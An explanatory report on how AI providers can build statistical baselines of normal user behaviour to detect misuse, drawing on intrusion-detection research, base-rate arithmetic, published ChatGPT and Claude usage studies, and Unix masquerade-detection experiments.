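# Baselines of normal user behaviour for detecting misuse of AI systems

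## What a baseline is and how a deviation raises an alarm

A baseline is a record, or a statistical model, of how people ordinarily use a system. A company that runs an AI system such as ChatGPT (OpenAI's chatbot) or Claude (Anthropic's) can build one from its logs and compare new activity with it to find misuse, meaning use that breaks the provider's rules or the law. For example, if an account has asked for help with school essays for a year and then sends four thousand requests for copies of bank login pages in one night, this sharp departure from its record gives the provider a reason to look. Computer security researchers developed this method in the 1980s to detect intruders on shared computers, and much of what they learned about its limits applies to AI services.

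A detector records ordinary activity for a while, scores each new piece of activity by its distance from that record, and flags any activity that scores above a threshold so that a person or another program can examine it. Training slides from NSRC, the Network Startup Resource Center, apply this to a mail server. The operator reads the logs every day and checks whether anyone is sending significantly more mail than usual, writing to many more recipients, or sending larger messages. As a warning, the slides cite a legitimate 1,600-page PDF of scanned images that their author had recently received, which a rule on message size would have flagged. Legitimate activity flagged as misuse is called a false positive, and false positives are the main difficulty with this method.

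A provider can build a baseline only from the data it keeps. Its logs may hold the text of prompts and answers. They usually also hold metadata, which is data about a request other than its text, such as its time, the volume of traffic, the network address and the payment method. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after responding, so a baseline for these customers has to be built almost entirely from metadata.

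### Anomalies and signatures

Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline, while signature detection flags activity that matches a known bad pattern, such as the code of a particular virus or the wording of a prompt that people already use to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Many security texts call signature detection "misuse detection", which is confusing because both methods look for misuse.

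A signature can only catch attacks that somebody has already seen and described. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in the most ambitious trial of its day, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the American military research agency. The laboratory simulated a network, inserted attacks into the traffic and tested several signature-based detectors on it. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. A designer can widen a signature to cover more variants of an attack, but it will then also match more innocent activity. Attackers who get hold of the signatures, as they will once a product is on sale, can change their methods until nothing matches.

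Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of known attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones, as well as employees who abuse access that the rules allow. It fails to detect misuse that looks ordinary, such as a fraudster asking a chatbot for one polite email about an unpaid invoice, as a great many office workers do. Axelsson pointed out that if a detector keeps learning, a patient attacker who gradually increases his activity may train it to treat his behaviour as normal. But the detector has to keep learning because ordinary use also changes over time, a process called drift. A baseline that nobody updates starts flagging people who take new jobs, students in exam season, and users who try what a newly released model can do.

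AI providers also use content classifiers, models that assess the content of a prompt or an answer without using the user's history, so they need no baseline. These classifiers are closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection because they are trained on examples of what their designers want to catch, though they can generalise to new wordings. Without the user's history, they cannot detect that one account has sent two thousand similar, harmless-looking questions in a day.

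Researchers were proposing to combine anomaly and signature detection by 1988, and the combination seems to have become standard commercial practice. Rapid7's *What Is Anomaly Detection?*, an undated page from a company that sells security monitoring, describes baselines of login times, data-transfer volumes and running processes as a supplement to rule-based detection. The page is evidence that firms sell the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

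### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, gave anomaly detection its standard form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that someone who breaks into a computer, or abuses legitimate access to it, will use it abnormally, so security violations should show up as abnormal patterns in its logs. The model did not depend on any particular machine, weakness or type of attack, which is partly why later systems could adopt it so easily.

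In this model, subjects are those who act, normally users, and objects are what they act on, such as files, programs and devices. Each time a subject acts on an object, the computer writes an audit record of the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. A profile summarises a subject's past behaviour towards an object in numbers, such as the count of events in a period, the time between two events or the amount of a resource that an action used. When a new audit record arrives, the system finds the relevant profiles, updates them and tests whether the new value is abnormal. If so, it writes an anomaly record with the event, the time and the profile that the event violated. A set of activity rules controls these steps and determines what happens next, such as alerting a security officer.

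Denning offered several statistical tests. One of them, which uses the mean and standard deviation, is easy to do by hand. Take an invented chatbot account, which is the subject, and let the object be the chatbot. Over ten working days the account sends 38, 46, 40, 34, 42, 42, 34, 46, 40 and 38 requests. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the days scatter around the mean, is 4. Those two numbers are the profile. The score of a new day is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

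score = (new value − mean) / standard deviation

A day with 52 requests scores (52 − 40) / 4 = 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so it passes. A day with 90 requests scores 12.5, which is above the threshold and produces an anomaly record.

Chebyshev's inequality, which Denning cited, limits how often an innocent day can score above 4. Whatever the shape of the data, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, so at most 1 in 16, or 6.25%, lie more than 4 away. If the daily counts followed the bell curve, the share would be about 6 in 100,000. Human activity seldom follows the bell curve at its extremes, because people have deadlines and sometimes write a script that sends a week's requests in an hour. The true rate lies somewhere between those two figures, and the provider has to measure it.

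The score of 12.5 also does not show what caused the deviation. The anomaly record is the same whether the user has a report due, has connected the account to a program, or has had their password stolen.

### Whose history counts as ordinary

Whether 90 requests is a lot depends on what they are compared with. A per-user baseline comes from one account's own history, like the profile just worked out. A peer-group baseline comes from accounts expected to behave alike, such as those of people in the same job. A population baseline comes from all the users of a service, or a sample of them. Denning's model already allowed for all three, since a profile could describe a single subject, a class of subjects or the whole system.

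Suppose the account belongs to a programmer whose colleagues average 85 requests a day with a standard deviation of 15. Her 90 requests are only a third of a standard deviation above that average, well within the normal range for her peer group. Compared with all users of a consumer chatbot, many of whom might ask two or three questions a day, she may be in the top fraction of a per cent, even on her quietest day. The three baselines give different results for the same day's work, and arithmetic can't settle which one the provider should use.

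Which baseline works best depends on the threat. A per-user baseline is the natural choice for detecting a stolen account, because the thief has to imitate one particular person. It is nearly useless against someone who opens an account to misuse it and does so from the first day, because misuse is then normal for that account. A new account also has no history to compare against, a gap that Denning's model filled by starting new subjects from a template. A population baseline works from an account's first hour, but it can wrongly flag specialists, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day. A peer-group baseline falls between the two and is often the best compromise inside a company, where the employer knows each person's job. The provider of a public chatbot usually does not know its users' jobs, so it has to guess their groups from the same behaviour it is trying to judge.

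### Why most alarms can be false

When the behaviour a detector looks for is rare, almost all of its alarms can be false even if the detector is highly accurate. Axelsson calls the error of overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, a term from statistics, and introduces it with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are therefore ill, so a patient with a positive result has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

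The same sum works for misuse, and it needs three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all accounts (or conversations) that are misuse. The detection rate, d, is the share of that misuse which the detector flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. Out of N accounts, N × b are misusing the service and the detector flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) are legitimate and it flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are misuse, so one divides the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

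precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson called this quantity the Bayesian detection rate, after Bayes' theorem, from which it follows. When b is very small, (1 − b) is practically 1, so the result depends on how f compares with b × d.

Axelsson applied it to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it would write a million audit records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each touching ten records, for a total of 20 intrusive records. A perfect detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%. Reducing the detection rate to a more realistic 70% only lowers precision to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which still seems low, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection, because there are 100 false alarms a day and only two real ones. Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore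 the alarm by that point. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm even when only half its warnings are false.

A public AI service is much larger than Axelsson's installation. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The other inputs to the calculation are assumptions: 1 user in 100,000 seriously misuses the service, the detector catches 90% of these users, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

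There are then 12,000 misusers, and the detector flags 10,800 of them. It also flags about 1.2 million people who have done nothing wrong. Its precision is therefore 10,800 out of roughly 1.21 million, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would open about 112 cases for each misuser they found, and at five minutes a case, the week's flags would take about 100,000 hours to review.

Holding the other assumptions fixed, the false-positive rate moves the result like this:

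| False-positive rate | Legitimate users flagged in a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 120,000 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | about 10,800 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | about 1,200 | 90% |

Catching more of the misuse would hardly improve precision. Even if the detector caught all 12,000, precision at the first of those rates would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the false-positive rate would have to be near 9 in a million, and a provider would need a very large sample of accounts it knew to be innocent to confirm that rate. For the test from Denning's model, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a rate of 9 in a million only if the threshold is 333 standard deviations from the mean. On a bell curve, about four and a half would be enough, but a provider that assumed a bell curve could wrongly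 flag more users if the rarest days in its logs didn't fit it.

The rates also depend on what the detector counts. These are weekly figures for accounts. If a legitimate user has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged each week, independent of other weeks, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is about 5%. A detector that judges each conversation separately gives a busy user many more chances to be falsely flagged.

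A provider can address the base-rate problem in two ways without a near-perfect detector. The first is to raise the base rate by looking at a narrower group. If another clue identifies a set of accounts in which 1 in 100 is misusing the service, the same detector has a precision of 90% within that set. The second is not to act on a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, from an operations research journal, applies the base-rate argument to users instead of log entries. Hackers are such a small part of the user population that the probability that a user is a hacker may not exceed 50% even after a signal. Acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper analyses policies that set a waiting time before responding.

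Under the assumptions above, one flag multiplies the odds that an account is misusing the service by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), from 1 in 100,000 to a little under 1 in 100. A second flag, if it were independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 900 again and bring the probability to 89%. But independence is hard to achieve. The toxicologist whose activity looks strange this week will look strange next week for the same reason, so her second flag adds almost no new evidence. Repeated flags are most informative when they come from different kinds of evidence, such as a change in network address and a change in the topics of the user's questions.

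Axelsson also compared the detectors of his time with his requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000. The detectors he classed as anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in the DARPA trial came close to the requirement, but he suspected that the trial made detectors look better than they were. The attacks varied between training and testing, but as far as he could tell the harmless background traffic did not, so the detectors were not tested on harmless activity that was new to them.

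Two other systems, a self-learning detector called Ripper and a statistical model known as a hidden Markov model, came near the mark. Both learned the normal sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for a handful of privileged Unix programs. Axelsson was wary of generalising from them. They probably stood out because the record of normal activity they learned from was so narrow. A mail program makes much the same calls in much the same order all day, whereas people's behaviour varies more, and varies most when they use a general-purpose chatbot.

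The arithmetic behind the base-rate argument still holds. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited the argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, and argued that researchers should study false positives as closely as the attacks they catch. That seems right for AI services too, because false flags show which legitimate uses the baseline failed to include.

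### Good results in papers, little use on networks

By 2010, many papers on anomaly detection in computer networks had reported excellent results, but very few networks relied on it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who both worked on network monitoring at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, tried to explain this gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had done so well at recommending products, reading handwriting and filtering spam, but so poorly at detecting anomalies in networks.

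Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning much better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful outliers. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and sorts new messages into one category or the other. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and must treat everything else as suspect. That is safe only in a closed world, where the training data cover all the legitimate activity that could ever happen, and the training data for a real network don't.

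The rest is about conditions in the field:

- Errors cost a great deal. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, whereas each false alarm on a network takes an analyst's time and a single missed attack can be ruinous.
- Traffic varies enormously, even within one network and even in its basic characteristics, so that "normal" is hard to pin down over short periods. It is steadier in large aggregates, where a single attack is also easier to lose.
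- There is what they called a semantic gap between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know. "This is unusual" does not amount to "this is an attack", and it certainly does not amount to "this breaks our rules", which differ from site to site.
- Sound evaluation was very difficult. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations would not share it, and researchers kept returning to public datasets derived from the DARPA trials, which were about ten years old.

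They also noted that attackers adapt to the detector, a problem that handwriting recognition doesn't have. They advised focusing on a particular threat, learning why the chosen features should reveal it, and examining the false positives by hand.

Some of this applies only to networks. A chatbot provider does not have to deal with packet traffic that varies erratically over short intervals. The shortage of data is a bigger problem for outside researchers than for a company with its own logs, although the company still lacks reliable labels for which users misused the system. A provider that stores conversations also has an advantage, because the reviewer of a flagged case can read what the user asked for, and text is much easier to interpret than packets.

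The other reasons apply to any open-ended service, and two of them probably apply with more force to AI. People bring a general-purpose model almost any task they can put into words, so the closed-world assumption holds even less well than it did on a university network in 2010. The semantic gap between unusual and forbidden is also wide when the rules depend on the user's purpose. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code can come from the programmer who has to fix it or from someone who means to exploit it, and the frequency of such requests does not reveal which.

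## What normal use of ChatGPT and Claude looks like

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish large studies of what people do with their chatbots. The researchers mostly wanted to know how AI affects work and did not design the studies to catch misuse. The studies are still the best public evidence of what a baseline for a general-purpose AI service would have to contain and why one is so hard to build.

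### How the two companies measured use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, analyses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, sampled at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories. The model was given up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The team compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

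By mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages. Writing and seeking information made up about 24% each, images and other media just over 7%, and technical help around 5%. Only 27% of messages in June 2025 were about paid work. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and only expressed a view or a feeling in 11%.

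The study covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so it left out business, enterprise and education customers, as well as developers whose software sends requests to the models through the API. It also left out people who weren't logged in, users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Excluding banned accounts makes the sample a cleaner record of legitimate use, but the sample still includes misusers whom OpenAI had not caught, and researchers can't use it to compare banned users with everyone else. The study's successor, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It also omits enterprise use, as well as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical work.

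Anthropic's counterpart is the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each drew on one week of conversations. For the newest, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, so it could measure use by the hour. The report covers ordinary chat, Cowork (a product for longer tasks), the coding agent Claude Code, and API traffic. In chat and Cowork, 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work of all kinds made up about a sixth.

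Those output shares exclude Claude Code and the API, where much of the programming happens. The API figures elsewhere in the report cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they miss customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers, although Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds all of them too. Neither company's main figures therefore show what is normal for a large part of business use.

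### The range of tasks

A category such as practical guidance is far too broad to describe normal behaviour. Its largest component, tutoring and teaching, makes up 10.2% of all ChatGPT messages and covers every subject people study. With finer categories, no single task accounts for much of the traffic. The Decoder reported that, in the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier. A baseline would also have to cover the other 81%.

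The mix also depends on the provider. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, whereas The Decoder put coding at 35% of Claude use in February 2026. The two studies count different things, and Chatterji and colleagues attributed an earlier gap of this kind partly to differences between the two products' users. Even so, OpenAI could not use Anthropic's baseline, and a small provider with few logs of its own could not safely use either company's.

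Claude use also varies widely by country. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports country scores from the Economic Index, where 1 means that a country's share of Claude use matches its share of the world's working-age population. Australia scores 6.40, about 46 times Haiti's 0.14. A baseline built from all users therefore reflects some countries far more than others. In Uruguay, the most common use is homework, which accounts for only 7.7% of conversations.

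A peer-group baseline for each occupation might reduce this variety. The ChatGPT study gives some support to this idea, since technical help made up 37% of work messages from people in computer jobs, 16% of those from engineers and scientists, and about 8% of those from everyone else. But the occupations looked much more alike when the team sorted messages by work activity. "Making decisions and solving problems" was one of the two most common activities in every occupational group with enough data to rank two.

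OpenAI also had trouble finding out what its users did for a living. An outside vendor matched about 130,000 users to public employment records, but only about 40,000 of them had a usable occupation. Use also varies by product within a single field. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions in which data analysis was 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of those in Claude Code.

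### Light and heavy users

In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, which is fewer than four a day. A provider that wants to set a threshold needs to know how far above that average the heaviest legitimate users are. Chatterji and colleagues had each user's daily message counts but published only totals and group averages. An outsider cannot tell from their paper whether one user in a hundred sends 90 messages in a day, or one in a hundred thousand.

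Anthropic's figures show that everyday conversations vary widely in their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app uses more than three times the median, or at least 15 times as many as the explanation. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A limit on tokens would therefore flag many people simply because of their jobs.

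People also become heavier users over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If the invented account used earlier to illustrate Denning's test grew at that rate, its average would rise from 40 requests a day to 60. If the provider had never updated the profile, an average day would then score (60 − 40) / 4 = 5, above the alarm threshold of 4, and the account would set off an alarm on most days without any misuse.

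### Drift after a launch

A new product can change a whole population's behaviour within weeks. In the year to July 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. The spike faded, but the share stayed well above its old level. In April, a detector trained on March logs would have been applied to many people doing something few had done before, almost all of them trying out a new feature.

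The same thing seems to have happened again a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the media share rose to 7.8% worldwide after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. That is only slightly higher than the 2025 figure, so either the share had fallen in between or the two datasets aren't quite comparable. The share also varied by country, and in Brazil and Colombia more than 10% of messages involved media.

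Launches can also take activity away from a service. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to around 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggested that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. Writing fell from 36% to 24% over the same year. Work messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the decline continued to the end of that year. Most of the fall in work's share came from existing users changing their habits, so giving new customers their own baseline would not correct for it.

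Some changes in use are easier to allow for because they recur at predictable times. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and recipe requests at six in the evening are 2.3 times their average rate. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on the 16th. A provider with a full year of logs can expect the tax surge to return, but it has no earlier logs from which to predict how people will use a newly released feature.

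The dates a provider samples can also affect its baseline. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, the week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the use it recorded as normal may have been people testing the new model.

### Agents that work at machine speed

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, sending its own requests, so how much a person types is no longer a reliable guide to how much the account does. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. Counting only human messages would make the Claude Code user look almost idle, while counting every request might make the same user look like a script.

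Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Their traffic therefore probably comes in bursts separated by long gaps, as a scheduled script's does.

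Anthropic's internal use of Claude has grown so fast that most fixed thresholds would fail. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, cites the company's stock-market filing, which reports that the value of this use, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That is equivalent to doubling every month for eight months. Any test that compared each month with the previous one would have raised an alarm every time.

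Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the model and has every reason to use it heavily. The 250-fold figure also measures money, so some of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Ordinary customers' use probably grows more slowly, but they use the same tools. Speed and volume are two of the few signals a provider can read from metadata alone, and they were once a fair way to tell a person from a program. Now that legitimate customers run programs too, speed is weak evidence that an account is breaking the rules, and providers have sometimes treated customers' third-party agents as malicious traffic.

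### Rare and forbidden are different properties

Because of the gap that Sommer and Paxson described between unusual and forbidden activity, there are four combinations to consider:

| | Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Editing an email; explaining a concept; swearing at a chatbot now and then | No clear case in the usage studies; sustained abuse of a chatbot is a candidate, but its frequency is unknown |
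| **Rare** | Data analysis in ChatGPT; a toxicologist's questions about poisons | Help with weapons development; covert influence operations |

Anomaly detection separates common use from rare use (the rows of this table), but a provider enforcing its rules needs to separate permitted use from misuse (the columns). The method works well only if the bottom row contains most of the misuse and little else. The usage studies suggest that it also contains a great deal of legitimate use. Data analysis, for example, made up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, but at the volume of June 2025 that would be roughly ten million messages a day.

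Evidence about the prohibited column comes from misuse reports. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, weapons development, biological misuse, fraud, and the copying of models. It draws on cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that such misuse happens, but not how often. Weapons work is presumably very rare. The frequency of fraud is harder to estimate because fraud can look like ordinary office email.

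Some objectionable behaviour, such as rudeness to chatbots, is common. Searchable, a company that sells "AI visibility" services, analysed more than 8 million messages that an opt-in panel of American users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports that 33% of the users had sent at least one swear word, insult or slur. The most common trigger was a chatbot failing to follow instructions. People who join a panel may not be typical, and the figure doesn't show how many users are habitually abusive, because one outburst in a year was enough to count. Still, it suggests that insults are too common to be much use to a detector that looks for unusual behaviour.

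A rule against all insults would therefore have put about a third of the panel in breach. Anthropic's much narrower rule, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Ordinary frustration, disagreement, creative writing and legitimate testing remain allowed, and Anthropic says its main response to abuse will still be to let Claude end the conversation. A per-user baseline could help establish whether abuse is sustained, because it would show how often the abuse recurs. To judge whether the abuse is needless, a person or a content classifier has to assess the messages themselves, because a novelist writing a cruel character and a tester probing the model's limits may both send hostile messages for weeks.

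The new rule also immediately changed whether some behaviour was allowed, though the behaviour was as common as before. It applies only to Claude users, so the same tirade typed into Gemini falls under Google's rules.

### What the studies could supply as a population baseline

Published usage shares by topic, hour, weekday and country would help a provider judge changes across its whole service. A provider that knows about the April tax surge can ignore it, but can look more closely if the same surge appears in one country in August with no deadline or product launch to explain it. Anthropic already uses Clio to analyse conversations in groups, sorting them into clusters that can reveal coordinated misuse. Usage figures can also help a provider roughly estimate how many legitimate users a proposed rule would catch before enforcing it. Despite its limits, the Searchable figure would be enough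 to rule out automatic warnings for swearing.

The studies are much less useful for judging a single account. The main ChatGPT sample has one message per conversation, so it cannot show how a legitimate conversation develops or which topics tend to occur together in one person's history. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, an average of 1.7 sessions each. For the survey in its June report, it sampled up to 20 sessions for each of about 9,700 respondents, so it can link sessions to a person, but it published only the patterns across groups.

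The labels are also less reliable for individuals than the percentages suggest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as the OpenAI study, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It reports how well its classifiers agreed with human labels, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use scored 0.82. The one for the user's intent scored 0.55, and its precision on the "Expressing" label was 0.35, so about two in three of the items it gave that label were mislabelled. Researchers who know the size of such an error can correct an overall share for it, but that correction does not help a user whom a provider suspends because of a wrong label.

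The privacy protections also remove from the published data some of the people whom a population baseline is most likely to flag by mistake. In the employment part of the ChatGPT study, the vendor released no figure for any group of fewer than 100 users. Chatterji and colleagues gave the example of 99 anaesthesiologists, who would be left out of the published results or counted in a broader category such as "medical professionals". This rule is sensible for a public study, but anaesthesiologists may well ask about sedatives and lethal doses far more often than most medical professionals do. A baseline built from the published categories would then make those questions look more unusual than they are for an anaesthesiologist.

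## Baselines for a single user: Unix command histories and Cloudflare's AI gateway

A per-user baseline avoids the anaesthesiologist's problem because it compares her questions about sedatives with the ones she asked last month. Denning's profiles could already work this way. The standard test of the idea, from 2001, used the commands people ran on Unix computers. The network company Cloudflare now has a commercial version that uses the cost of each user's AI sessions.

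### The masquerade experiment

A masquerader is someone who uses another person's account, for instance by using a computer while its owner is away. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (*Computer Intrusion*, 2001) tested whether a profile of the owner's past commands could reveal a masquerader. Data from real intrusions were very hard to get, partly because system operators were reluctant to admit that intrusions had happened, so the team made its own data.

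The dataset contained the first 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users. Some users took a few days to generate that many, and others took a few months. For privacy, the team recorded only the user and the name of each command, not its arguments (the file names and options that follow the name). The records showed that someone had opened a file, but not which file. They also included commands that nobody had typed, because running a script logged every command inside it.

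The team picked 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as intruders. It cut each target's history into 150 blocks of 100 commands. The first 50 blocks, or 5,000 commands, were clean history for training the profile. The team inserted blocks of the intruders' commands at random into the other 100. An intruder had a 1% chance of appearing after a block without one, and an 80% chance of staying for the next block once present. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up 4.74% of the test data, and left 21 of the 50 targets with none. The people running the detectors did not know how many intrusions there were or where they were.

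All the intruders were ordinary users doing their normal work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, because a real masquerader would probably do something odd and be easier to spot.

The six methods differed in what they measured:

| Method | What it measures | Intruder blocks detected | Genuine blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
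| Bayes one-step Markov | Whether commands follow one another as they did in the user's history | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | The same over the ten previous commands, or plain command frequencies if many commands are unfamiliar | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | How many extra bytes the block needs when a program compresses it together with the history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match | How closely each run of ten commands resembles a run in the history | 36.8% | 3.7% |
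| IPAM | How often the next command is one of the four that the profile predicts | 41.1% | 2.7% |

The team aimed for 1% false alarms with the first four methods, but all four produced more. With thresholds adjusted to give 5% false alarms, the best methods missed about 30% of the intruder blocks, and at 1% they missed about 70%. Observing more blocks helped only a little. At 1% false alarms, most methods had caught between 40% and 50% of the intrusions after ten blocks, or a thousand commands.

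Intruders were also far more common here than they would be in most offices. They produced 4.74% of the blocks, and about 58% of the blocks flagged by the uniqueness method were theirs. If intruders produced one block in 10,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 0.3% of flagged blocks were theirs.

### How the uniqueness method scores a block

The uniqueness method is the simplest of the six to compute, and it did better than the others at false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%. It relies on the fact that almost half of the different commands in the training data had only one user. If an account runs commands that its owner has never used and that few other people use, someone else may be using it.

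For each command in a block, the method multiplies three numbers: how many times the command appears, its rarity and a weight. It adds up the results and divides by the number of commands in the block:

score = sum of (times used × rarity × weight) / commands in the block

Rarity is 1 minus the share of all users who have run the command, so a command that everyone has run has a rarity of 0. The weight is +1 if the account's owner has never run the command. If she has, the weight is negative, and its size is her rate of using the command divided by the sum of all users' rates. Familiar commands therefore lower the score, especially those she uses more than anyone else.

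Take an invented block of 100 commands:

- 45 are `ls`, which lists files. All 50 users have run it, so its rarity is 0 and it adds nothing.
- 20 are a statistics program that she and nine others use. Its rarity is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Her rate makes up half of the total, so its weight is −0.5, and it adds 20 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −8.
- 35 are a network tool that she has never run and only two other users have. Its rarity is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96, and it adds 35 × 0.96 × 1 = 33.6.

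The score is (0 − 8 + 33.6) / 100 = 0.256, which is above the team's threshold of 0.2319, so this block raises an alarm. The team set the threshold by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training data, scoring it and taking the 99th percentile of the scores. If the network tool had appeared only 20 times, with `ls` making up the difference, the score would have been 0.112 and the block would have passed. If an intruder ran only commands that everyone uses, the score would be zero.

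Updating the profile was awkward because adding an intruder's block by mistake would make his rare commands look familiar. The team therefore added a block only when its score was below −0.05. With the compression method, however, adding only unsuspicious blocks lowered the average score, and the threshold fell with it, until normal variation began to look like an intrusion.

The uniqueness method also depends on other users' histories. It uses the number of other users who run each command, and it worked better with a single threshold for all 50 users than with individual ones. Not every method needs other users' data. In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo describe an experiment by Wang and Stolfo in which detectors trained only on the user's own commands did about as well as detectors also trained on other people's.

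### What later work on the same data found

Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, used naive Bayes, a method from text classification. It ignores the order of the commands, adds up how typical each one is of the account's owner and of the other 49 users, and picks the better fit. It detected 61.5% of 100-command intruder blocks, with 1.3% false alarms. Maxion and Townsend still considered this unfit for real use, and pointed out that a sensible intruder would finish in far fewer than 100 commands. With blocks of ten commands, detection fell to 50.4% and false alarms rose to 2.1%.

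Their error analysis is more useful to an AI provider than their improved score. They tested each user's profile against the commands of the other 49, which showed who was easy to impersonate. Nobody could pass as User 30, who ran only five different commands. User 12's profile accepted 60% of the blocks of commands that came from other people. The three easiest users to impersonate were among the four whose habits were closest to the average. If the same is true of chatbots, a per-user baseline would give the least protection to the many people with typical habits, such as asking for recipes and help with emails.

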